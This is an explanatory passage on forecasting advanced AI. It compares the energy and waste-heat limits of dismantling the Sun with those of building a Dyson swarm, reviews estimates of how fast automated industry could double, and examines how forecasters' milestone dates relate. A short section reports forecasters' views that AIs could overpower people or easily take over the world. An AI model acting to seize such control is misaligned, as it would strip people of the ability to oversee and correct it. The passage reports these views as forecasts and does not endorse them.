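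That much material is available, so correcting the arithmetic doesn't rule out the idea. The assumption about weight is more doubtful, because each reactor would have to produce as much power as about 100 large power stations from only 1,000 tonnes of equipment, including its cooling system.

### Getting rid of the heat

Energy that goes into lifting matter does not have to end up as heat, but any energy the machinery wastes does. In space the only way to lose heat continuously, without throwing away hot material, is to radiate it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the maximum power that a surface of area *A* can radiate at temperature *T*:

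> *P* = *σAT*⁴

Here *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 1,000 K (about 730 °C), each square metre radiates at most 57,000 watts.

Suppose the machinery wastes one joule for every joule it puts into lifting. Packing more radiators into the same space eventually stops helping, because they absorb one another's heat. What matters is then the size of the outer surface. For radiators at 1,000 K, the smallest sphere that could shed the heat is:

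| Time to lift half the Sun | Waste heat, compared with the Sun's output | Radius of the sphere, in Earth–Sun distances |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million years | 1 times | 0.15 |
| 10,000 years | 1,600 times | 6, just beyond Jupiter |
| 1,000 years | 16,000 times | 19, about as far as Uranus |
| 100 years | 160,000 times | 61, twice as far as Neptune |
| 10 years | 1.6 million times | 190 |

Better engineering could relax these limits but not remove them entirely. Running the radiators at 2,000 K would cut the required radius to a quarter, and wasting a tenth as much energy would cut it to about a third. Dismantling the Sun ten times faster would still require ten times the radiating area.

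Dismantling the Sun in 10,000 years would almost certainly sterilise the Earth, unless someone went to great lengths to shield it, because the planet would be inside a sphere of radiators at 730 °C. Harry simulated the Sun's natural future and found that its output will peak at nearly 2,800 times the present level when it becomes a red giant. The waste heat from dismantling it in 10,000 years would be more than half of that peak.

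Turning the matter into machines could release more heat than lifting it. The Sun is about 70% hydrogen by mass, and most of the rest is helium, so there is little carbon, silicon or iron to build with. Making more would require fusion, and just fusing the hydrogen in half the Sun into helium would release about 4.5 × 10⁴⁴ joules, more than 2,000 times the energy needed for lifting. Over 10,000 years, that would average nearly four million times the Sun's output. The builders could avoid this by storing most of the hydrogen as fuel, but forecasters would then have to decide whether the stored hydrogen counts as part of a machine.

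### Proposed ways of removing the matter

Star lifting is the deliberate removal of matter from a star. Scoggins and Kipping credit the idea to David Criswell, who proposed it in 1985. In one of Criswell's designs, particle accelerators in a ring around the Sun exchange beams of charged particles, which create a magnetic field strong enough to hold the ring up. The operators switch the field off, let the ring fall towards the Sun, and switch it back on. The field stops the fall and squeezes the Sun, which drives gas out at the poles.

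Other designs heat small patches of the surface so that more gas escapes. Harry describes a swarm of mirrors or collectors that directs sunlight back onto the Sun until particles there exceed the escape velocity. Mirrors alone could not do this, because focused light cannot heat its target far above the temperature of its source. At the temperature of the Sun's surface, hydrogen atoms move at about 11 kilometres per second, and they would need to move nearly 60 times faster to escape. The collectors would have to convert the light into electricity to power lasers or particle beams.

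The physicist Matthew Caplan designed an engine that would use matter from the Sun to move the solar system. Freethink's *Move the sun, save the earth* explains that the engine collects the solar wind, the thin stream of gas the Sun gives off, and uses a Dyson sphere to increase the supply. It fuses some of this gas to power a jet pointing away from the Sun, while a second jet pushes against the Sun and keeps the engine from falling in. One of Taylor's commenters thought such an engine could be adapted to eat the Sun by keeping most of the gas.

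Researchers have worked out little of the engineering for these methods. In Vice's *Physicist Proposes Turning the Sun Into a Gigantic Engine*, Caplan said that nobody had previously done the math for star-moving machines, and his own calculations assume maximum efficiency. Scoggins and Kipping set the engineering aside and calculated how quickly someone would have to remove matter to stop the Sun from brightening as it ages. Harry's simulation also leaves out the machinery and models how the Sun would respond.

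All these proposals are far slower than eating the Sun would have to be:

| Proposal or limit | Matter removed per year (kilograms) | Time to remove half the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Scoggins and Kipping, to keep sunlight on Earth constant | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 50 billion years |
| Caplan's engine | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 32 billion years |
| Harry, to keep Earth habitable for longer | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 20 billion years |
| All the Sun's present output, used with perfect efficiency | 6 × 10²² | 16 million years |
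| Taylor's outer limit | 10²⁶ | 10,000 years |

Taylor's limit requires removing about 17 Earth masses a year, two million times Harry's rate. A civilization that used only sunlight would probably take longer than 16 million years, because the Sun would dim as it lost mass. The slow rates come from designs meant to preserve the Sun or move it, so they don't show that faster removal is impossible. However, nobody has published a workable plan for eating the Sun.

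### Why a Dyson swarm is so much easier

A Dyson swarm only has to intercept the Sun's light, so its builders can get their material from a planet or asteroids. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly machines could dismantle Mercury to build one. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho cite this work as an example of exploratory engineering, the study of technologies that known physics allows and that people might plausibly reach.

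Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Half of that, made into reflectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would surround the Sun with 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Mercury's binding energy is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes.

The builders would not have the whole Sun's output at the start, so Armstrong and Sandberg have them begin with a small solar array and use its power to launch material for more collectors. They make five assumptions:

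- A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors gets back to Mercury as usable energy.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the available energy goes into launching material, and processing and losses take the rest.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

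Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The collectors' total area doubles about 55 times as it grows from one square kilometre to a complete sphere, so the average doubling time is about seven months. This is much shorter than the five-year processing time because, in five years, one square kilometre of panels gathers enough energy to launch the material for nearly 700 more.

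The calculation treats energy as the main constraint. It assumes that factories can always process material from Mercury within five years, whether the amount is about 3,000 tonnes a day, as at the start, or a large part of the planet. It also assumes that the equipment on Mercury survives the heat, although Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's core might be a problem.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines the heat more closely. If all the Sun's output reached Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The launch equipment would melt long before that. The essay therefore asks how long the work would take at temperatures that equipment might survive, if each joule used for lifting produced another joule of heat. Applying its method gives:

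| Surface temperature | What happens at about this temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known materials melt | 53 years |
| 3,000 K | Much of Mercury's material boils | 170 years |
| 2,000 K | Much of Mercury's material melts | 850 years |
| 1,000 K | Rock is still mostly solid | 14,000 years |

A strict reading of the 2013 assumptions suggests that only a tenth of the energy would go into lifting and the rest would become heat on Mercury. Each of these durations would then be nine times longer, so the 31-year figure is too optimistic for a project that launches everything from Mercury's surface.

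But a swarm probably doesn't need all of Mercury. Caplan estimated that a swarm would have about 30% of the planet's mass, a figure that the educational video channel Kurzgesagt used. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the reflectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held in place by struts. Sandberg now favours even lighter collectors, which would need only the material in the largest asteroids.

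Using less material also reduces the heat. Removing a small fraction *α* of a planet's mass takes about 5*α*/3 of the planet's binding energy, so taking 1% of Mercury would cut the 850 years at 2,000 K to about 14 years. Mining many asteroids would spread the heat over a much larger area. Building a swarm within decades is therefore physically plausible if the factories can multiply quickly enough.

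### Two different thresholds

The two projects differ by a factor of about 100 billion in energy:

| | Dyson swarm | Eating half the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Matter to lift | At most Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms | 10³⁰ kilograms |
| Energy for lifting | At most 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ joules |
| Time at the Sun's full output | 79 minutes | 16 million years |
| Power source needed to finish in 10,000 years | Sunlight | Fusion at about 1,600 times the Sun's output |
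| Plausible minimum time | Decades | Centuries to thousands of years, with radiators as large as the planets' orbits |

The minimum times are rough because they depend on how efficient and heat-resistant machines can become, but they differ enough to change a forecast. With a limit of 100 years, an AI that could build a complete Dyson swarm might never qualify as strong enough to eat the Sun, however intelligent it became. With a limit of 10,000 years, the same AI might pass both thresholds at nearly the same date, because it would have time to build the swarm and then use it to develop fusion on the necessary scale.

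Skade's forecast therefore moved to a different physical project when it switched from the Sun to Dyson spheres. These limits still allow an early start to Sun-eating, because AI could lift its first tonne of solar matter thousands of years before it finished.

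## Estimating how long the building would take

A Dyson swarm is physically possible within decades, but only if factories can multiply fast enough to build it. Few people have estimated this rate, and Denain and Ho want to fill that gap. In Epoch AI's newsletter, they propose defining a technology concretely, stating assumptions about the AI, and estimating the time or resources needed. Their example of a concrete definition is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.

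Denain and Ho expect some readers to object that people have already done this. They reply that most earlier work either measures the economy as a whole or borrows growth rates from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that physical things can multiply quickly, but they are weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineering is closer to what Denain and Ho want, but it rarely specifies what kind of AI does the work.

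Denain and Ho point to two past successes to argue that such estimates can be useful even though the future is uncertain. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion and calculated that liquid fuels could carry one away from Earth, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before anyone did it reliably. Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failures. The examples also support only part of the method, because both men showed that something was possible, which is easier than estimating how long it would take.

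The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest modelling weaker AI instead. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the weaker AIs needed a century, the smarter ones might still find a quicker way, so this method gives only an upper bound on the building time.

### A solar power system that copies itself

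Denain and Ho know of only one public estimate of the kind they want. Its author is Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder calculates how fast an energy supply could grow if robots did all the work. The calculation starts from the energy payback time, *P*, which is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If all that energy goes into building more of the same system, then

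> shortest doubling time = *P* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69*P*

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, mainly because their panels have to last for decades outdoors. Binder's panels only have to last a year, since newer ones would soon vastly outnumber them. They are sheets of plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that machines unroll across the ground and pin down with steel staples. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light strongly, generate the electricity. Batteries made from iron ore store some of the electricity for the night, and power lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. In about 10 days, the complete system generates as much energy as it took to build.

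That would allow a doubling every week. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and allowing time to process materials and get the factories running raises it to 16. Binder's other versions of the design, with shorter power lines or no batteries, take between 9 and 23 days to double. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, doubling would take about a month.

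The design assumes plenty of robots and decades of engineering progress. Nobody yet makes the perovskite panels on a large scale, and the battery catalyst, which would have to last a year, has only worked for hundreds of hours in tests. More seriously, the calculation covers only energy. In Binder's model of an automated economy that uses today's production methods, making energy free shortens the minimum doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then hold back growth. Binder thinks robots and computer chips may be even harder to multiply because their supply chains are so long. He has therefore shown only that energy need not stop industry from doubling every few weeks.

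### How fast all of industry could double

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates how fast the economy as a whole could grow. It uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and replaces the workers with robots and computers. The economy would double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything it produced, or every 14 to 26 months if people consumed a plausible share of the output. The calculation assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates construction delays for each industry separately and still gets a doubling time of about a year.

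*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) explains why building would be so much faster than it is today. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building many more factories makes little sense without workers to staff them. An economy that can manufacture its own workers doesn't have this limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

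Other researchers also expect rapid growth. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without human workers, even if people still did all the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even months. In one of their examples, factories could build an equal number of new factories in two years, but they spend a quarter of their capacity on other goods, so their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

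The first doublings would be slower because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on an online forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables can show how quickly factories could make more factories but not whether people would allow it.

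### What could hold industry back

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against very rapid growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in such growth is still unwarranted. A Dyson swarm is more doubtful because it requires dozens of doublings, and most of the replies to these arguments cover only the first few.

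**Human tasks.** Some work may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. He expects AI to have learned those jobs too by then. But a 20-fold increase is little more than four doublings, and production would have to grow trillions of times to capture all the Sun's output. Over that much growth, a shortage of workers would eventually become a limit even if only one task in a million still required people.

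Binder's solar design would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use. Builders could take iodine from seawater and redesign the panels to avoid caesium. They would run out of land soon afterwards, because covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly eight doublings of present energy use.

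A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, because chip factories are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more capacity. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied chip production in detail.

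MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They accept that experiments take time and equipment, but argue that AI could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that fast progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others.

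That last reply doesn't apply to a Dyson swarm, since a breakthrough in mathematics can't replace a missing method of mining Mercury. The estimated speedup also depends heavily on the model. In a footnote that credits the idea to Trammell, the same paper considers the case where extra researchers soon run out of useful work and have to wait for experiments. Ten million times the research effort then speeds up progress only about 13 times, or less if ideas also become harder to find.

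Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Besiroglu and Erdil still expect explosive economic growth, but they think it will take many such changes at once.

A government could forbid the factories. Binder expects a ban to delay growth without stopping it, because the industry would move to more permissive countries. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rivals. This is a strong argument against relying on national bans. It is weaker against an agreement among all the major powers, although Binder notes that they would also have to stop every other country from building the factories for as long as the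 temptation lasted.

### From doublings to years

People easily misjudge how far repeated doubling goes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1995 proposal by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for a colony of robots, called auxons, that would use sunlight, dirt and air to build more robots and solar panels. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* reported that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. Covering North America would actually take about 16 years, because ten years allows only 20 doublings, enough to cover about 2% of New Mexico.

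For a Dyson swarm, the starting point is the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that people use today. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times as much, so the number of doublings is

> log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

This is one more than for Christiano's Dyson sphere, which would capture only about half the Sun's light. The time required depends on how quickly the doublings come:

| Growth in energy supply | 1,000 times today's energy (10 doublings) | All the Sun's output (44 doublings) |
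|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 280 years | 1,200 years |
| One doubling a year | 10 years | 44 years |
| One doubling a month | 10 months | 3 years 8 months |
| One doubling a week | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| One doubling a year at first, twice as fast after every five doublings, but never faster than one every 16 days | 7½ years | 10½ years |
| One doubling a year for the first 13, then one every five years | 10 years | 168 years |

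A thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use would bring it to only one part in 19 billion of the Sun's output. If energy use grew at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level less than a quarter of the way through the project.

The result is different if growth speeds up. *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought essay, estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The accelerating example in the table uses the slow end of that range, and the first 10 doublings take more than two-thirds of the total time. In that case, a complete swarm might be only three years away when energy reaches 1,000 times today's level. If growth instead slowed once industry moved into space, the swarm could still be more than 150 years away at that point.

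In an Epoch AI podcast, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman disagreed about how long it would take to build a Dyson sphere, starting from an imagined world with perhaps billions of robots by about 2038. One suggested five years or less, which would require a doubling about every six weeks. The other expected it to take longer, and thought growth ten times faster than today's seemed achievable, which would still mean a build time of more than a century. Growth at 100 times today's rate would probably run into some obstacle, though neither could say what.

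### What the doublings leave out

The table assumes that the builders already have the technology. If the necessary research would take people 300 years at today's pace, AI that made a century of progress every decade would still need 30 years. Construction at one doubling a month would take far less time than that, so a forecaster who counted only the doublings would leave out most of the time needed.

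Most of the growth would also have to happen in space. After about 13 doublings, power use would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Heat would become a problem sooner. If the power came from fusion or from collectors in space, using 1,000 times today's energy on Earth would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C, even without counting effects on clouds or ice. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

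Launching a whole swarm from Earth would be impractical, but the builders might only have to launch the first factory. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* presents self-copying machines on the Moon as a way around high launch costs, because they would use local material. The machines would have to be able to make everything they need, which engineers call closure. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* defines closure as covering all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that the system uses. No existing factory comes close to this, and according to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself is the entire economy.

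Even a small gap in closure would be serious. If a swarm used half of Mercury's mass and only a millionth of that had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, the builders would have to launch about 165 trillion tonnes. That is more than 1,000 times what people now mine and harvest in a year.

Distance would slow growth as well. Energy spent on a collector that has not yet started work can't help to build anything else. In Binder's model, the cost of this waiting grows exponentially with the delay. For a system with an energy payback time *P* and a single delay *τ* between spending the energy and switching on the collector, the maximum growth rate *g* satisfies

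> *gP* e^(*gτ*) = 1

and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*. Applied to collectors in space that pay back their energy in 10 days, the formula gives:

| Delay before each collector starts work | Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 10 months |
| 1 month | 20 days | 2.4 years |
| 6 months | 2 months | 7 years |
| 5 years | 11 months | 40 years |

The collectors are equally efficient in every row, so the whole difference comes from waiting. Moving material between planets usually takes months, so doubling times of days or weeks from designs on Earth are hard to apply. Builders could reduce the delay by keeping mines, factories and collectors close together, but waste heat limits how much industry can fit around a single planet.

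Growth could also slow for a while at any stage. If 43 doublings took a month each and one took 20 years, the total would be nearly 24 years. The last doubling may be among the hardest because it requires as many new collectors as already exist, after the most convenient material has been used. A forecaster who counts a swarm as built when it captures 1% of the Sun's output can leave out the last six or seven doublings.

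Depending on the doubling time, a Dyson swarm can take anywhere from a few years to several decades or more to build. The doubling time matters much less for eating the Sun, because shedding the waste heat would probably add centuries or more, whether the industry that did the lifting took four years to build or 44.

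## How the dates of different milestones relate

A forecaster can often use the date of one milestone to estimate the date of another, but the method depends on how the two are related. Sometimes one milestone must come first by definition. A finished Dyson swarm would supply far more than 1,000 times the energy people use today, so energy supply must pass that level before the swarm is finished. A consistent forecaster therefore gives the thousandfold rise at least as high a probability as the finished swarm by any given date. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 broke this kind of rule as a group when they dated the automation of every occupation decades after the automation of every task.

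In other cases, people only expect milestones to come in a certain order, and they may be wrong. In a November 2023 LessWrong dialogue about timelines with Kokotajlo and other colleagues, Cotra expected AI agents to book flights, reserve tables and do people's shopping before they could finish programming tasks that take an expert more than an hour. A little over a year later, she reported that the programming had come first. Agents could do self-contained work that took programmers several hours, but she still had no use for them herself.

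One milestone can also be evidence about another even if it isn't a step towards it. Cotra asked Erdil, the third forecaster in the dialogue, to imagine an AI that had practised on several kinds of video game and then became decent at an entirely new kind within about an hour. Erdil said this would move him substantially towards her earlier dates, because he thinks today's AI is poor at learning unfamiliar work. Cotra doesn't think AI needs that skill to speed up AI research, since companies can train it directly on research tasks.

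### The likely order

The definitions fix only some of the order from the Automated Coder to eating the Sun:

| Likely order | Do the definitions fix it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, then Superhuman AI Researcher | Yes | A Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, then Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Almost | AI research is a cognitive task, though it could be one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows |
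| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, then superintelligence | Yes | AI much better than the best people is also at least as good as they are |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, then adequacy in AI production | No | Production needs robots, but less capable AI might keep a few factories going |
| Adequacy, then parity, then supremacy in AI production | Yes | Each requires more from machines working alone |
| Supremacy in AI production, then the ability to build a Dyson swarm | No | AI might meet a distant deadline while human help was still useful |
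| Ability to build a Dyson swarm, then the ability to eat the Sun | No | Eating the Sun takes far more energy, but the two thresholds may have different time limits |
| Energy use 1,000 times today's, then a finished Dyson swarm | Yes, if someone uses the energy | The swarm supplies trillions of times today's energy |
| Start of Sun-eating, then half the Sun gone | Yes | The work has to start before it can finish |

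The definitions sometimes determine the order of the milestones, but not the time between them. A single new AI system could pass several of these milestones on the same day.

Milestones about political control are harder to place in the sequence. In 2023 Kokotajlo expected AI to become able first to do 99% of remote work, then to overpower people, then to do 99% of all work. He thought all three would probably happen in the same year, possibly the same month, but that actually replacing workers would take longer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that by the time AI reaches supremacy in AI production, every country will depend on a fully automated military, and AIs could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

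Both forecasters therefore expect people to be at AI's mercy before AI can build anything on the scale of the Sun. This order is plausible, but the definitions don't guarantee it, because the Sun threshold is defined by what AI could do if nobody opposed it.

### Forecasters who dated more than one milestone

Paired forecasts from the same person are more informative than dates from different people, because that person presumably had one picture of the future in mind. The dates in this table are medians unless it says otherwise:

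| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, 2027 | Energy use 1,000 times higher, 2031 | 4 years between medians |
| Erdil, 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, 2063 | Energy use 1,000 times higher, 2177 | 114 years between medians |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI doing human jobs, no date given | Dyson sphere, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 | A couple of years |
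| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI research, around 2030 | Supremacy in AI research, around 2031 | Up to a year |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI research fully automated, 2030 or 2031 | AI better than every human at any job, about 2033 | Probably under a year |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 2034 | AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 2034 | AI able to produce a century of technological progress in a year | 10 years |

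In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra's median forecast for remote jobs was 13 years away, or 2036. Her forecast for energy use appears there only as a curve on a rough graph.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree even more about energy than about jobs. A thousandfold rise takes 10 doublings, so Kokotajlo's four years would mean a doubling about every five months, while Erdil's 114 years would mean one every 11 years, or growth of about 6% a year.

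A reader calculated that if energy use grew steadily from 2023 to Kokotajlo's date of 2031, it would be about 32 times higher by 2027, and offered to bet €10,000 that it wouldn't be. Kokotajlo replied that he expected the same energy use in 2027 as the reader did, because nearly all the growth would come after superintelligence. Energy statistics therefore can't yet show which of them is right.

The size of a gap also depends on where the forecaster starts counting. Christiano told Patel that AI labour would become valuable compared with human labour well before AI could do everything people do. A Dyson sphere could therefore come a couple of years after the first point and still be only weeks or months after the second.

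### Which gaps rest on an argument

The most extensive arguments concern the time between automated AI research and much better AI. In Patel's August 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said that AIs as good as the best human researchers might make four or five years of progress in one year. He expects companies to train AI on many small research tasks whose results a computer can check, and he thinks improvements to AI usually add up without interfering with one another.

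Patel tested this idea on the past. If AI research had been automated when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it would have had to produce something like Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos 5 within a year, using only the computers of the time. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as much computing power to train. Better methods would have to make up for that thousandfold shortage, and if they can't, the gap could be several years.

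Cotra sketches a similar argument. She puts only a year between parity in research and supremacy because, at parity, there would in effect be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. She gives no rate in this argument for building the robots that supremacy in production would also require.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a probability distribution for each gap between milestones. He gives a 25% chance that AI will go from doing most knowledge work to surpassing the top geniuses in less than a year, 50% for less than four years and 75% for less than ten. (One AI could surpass them in physics and another in music.) His main evidence is that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from first beating a professional to beating everyone. Against this, he notes that AI has much less data to learn from once it is better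 than people.

Alexander's range for AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year is wider. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives less than two years after knowledge-work AI and a 25% chance that it arrives more than 50 years after. This milestone is closer to the Sun threshold because it assumes that the AI controls laboratories and factories. He argues that the gap could be long because people usually have to tinker with one generation of technology before they can invent the next. If each generation took more than a year to spread, no AI could produce a century of progress in a year.

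He replies that people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 BC to 4000 BC, so very large accelerations are possible. But that acceleration took about 6,000 years and enormous population growth, so it is weak evidence that AI could repeat it within a decade.

Estimates of the time between an AI milestone and a later one that requires physical construction are closer to assumptions. When a reader asked Kokotajlo what would take four years after the automation of remote work, he had to reconstruct his reasoning. He later described the schedule as AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and an economy of self-copying robots within about three years after that. Erdil has long distrusted arguments for extreme conclusions, and he gave a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years as an example of such a conclusion. Kokotajlo assumed very fast growth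 and Erdil mostly assumed that surprises would prevent it, but neither worked out how quickly factories could multiply.

The same disagreement appears over self-sufficient AI, which would also need robots and factories. In Asterisk, Cotra considers it nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

### Why medians don't add up

It is tempting to add the median time until AI is capable to the median time for building and call the result the median date of the finished project. This usually gives a date that is too early. Suppose AI becomes capable of building a Dyson swarm after 1, 4 or 15 years, and the building then takes 2, 10 or 40 years. If all the possibilities are equally likely and the two stages are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

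| | Building takes 2 years | Building takes 10 years | Building takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable after 1 year | 3 years | 11 years | 41 years |
| AI is capable after 4 years | 6 years | 14 years | 44 years |
| AI is capable after 15 years | 17 years | 25 years | 55 years |

The median times for the two stages are 4 and 10 years, which add up to 14, but the median of the nine totals is 17 because the long delays are much further above the median than the short ones are below it. In five of the nine cases, at least one stage takes its maximum time, which makes the total at least 17 years.

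The result depends on how the stages are related. A government that restricted both AI and factories could delay both stages together. If the stages are perfectly correlated, the possible totals are 3, 14 and 55 years, so the median is 14. Adding the medians is then correct, but the chance of finishing in three years rises from one in nine to one in three. The stages could also have the opposite relationship, for example if AI that arrived late found more robots already in place. If the totals are then 14, 17 and 41 years, the median is again 17.

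Averages are simpler because they add up whatever the correlation, so the average total here is always 24 years. But if a forecaster thinks the swarm might never be built, their forecast has no finite average.

Subtracting one median date from another can also misstate the median time between two events. In the example, the median date of the finished swarm is 13 years after the median date of capable AI, although the median building time is only 10 years. Greenblatt points out that his own medians for automated AI research and for AI that beats everyone at any job are two or three years apart, but he expects the second within a year of seeing the first. The 114 years between Erdil's medians may also be much longer or shorter than his median for the time between the two events.

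Alexander's figures give a more realistic sum. He gives knowledge-work AI a 25% chance of arriving within about 1 year of 2026, a 50% chance within 8 years and a 75% chance within 19. For the step after that, to a century of progress in a year, the corresponding figures are 2, 10 and 50 years. Adding the medians gives 2044. A rough calculation that treats the three figures for each stage as equally likely, and the two stages as independent, gives a median of 2047. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI reaches both milestones by the late 2030s, which is earlier than either estimate because that scenario leaves out the long delays.

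Breaking a forecast into stages can also expose an inconsistency. Christiano told Patel that the probabilities he had just given for separate stages probably implied about a 60% chance of a Dyson sphere by 2040, not the 40% he had stated. He didn't know which figure he would prefer after thinking about it, and said all of them were made up.

All these sums date the finished project. A slow building stage may not delay the capability threshold at all.

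### How three forecasters would react to the same news

Near the end of the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo described a scenario in six stages and asked the others how likely they would think AGI was by 2027 after each stage. At stage 4, millions of people treat AI agents as co-workers, and researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive. At stage 5, AI does basically all of the leading company's AI research.

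Their answers show how strong they thought the evidence would be. If *p* is a probability, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). A Bayes factor is the number by which new evidence multiplies the odds. It equals how many times more likely the evidence is if the prediction is true than if it is false.

| | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2027 at the start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Chance after stage 4 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
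| Chance after stage 5 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Bayes factor from the start to stage 4 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Bayes factor from stage 4 to stage 5 | 2 | 2 | 44 |

The three forecasters started with very different estimates but largely agreed on how informative the first four stages would be. Erdil's estimate jumps at stage 5 because he took the scenario to mean that AI was doing nearly all the work of running an AI company. He said that if AI could do only the research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all.

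This difference matters more now that many forecasters expect automated AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo has since said the world has roughly reached stage 4, a few months later than in the scenario.

### Skade's revised forecast

Skade's forecasts are a real example of someone moving the date of a physical milestone after a success in programming. In spring 2025 Skade gave a programming rating of 4000 only a 10% chance within nine months, with a median of two and a half years. After about six months, an OpenAI system won the university programming finals, which Skade counted as roughly equivalent. In *I updated my timelines* (2025), Skade then gave much earlier dates for Dyson-sphere-level capability than the spring forecast had given for the start of Sun-eating:

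| Chance | Start of Sun-eating, forecast in spring 2025 | Dyson-sphere-level capability, forecast in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years, or spring 2028 | 1 year, or October 2026 |
| 50% | 12 years, or spring 2037 | 3.3 years, or early 2029 |
| 90% | 37 years, or spring 2062 | 18 years, or autumn 2043 |

The median moved about eight years earlier. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a programming milestone, by only about a year and a half.

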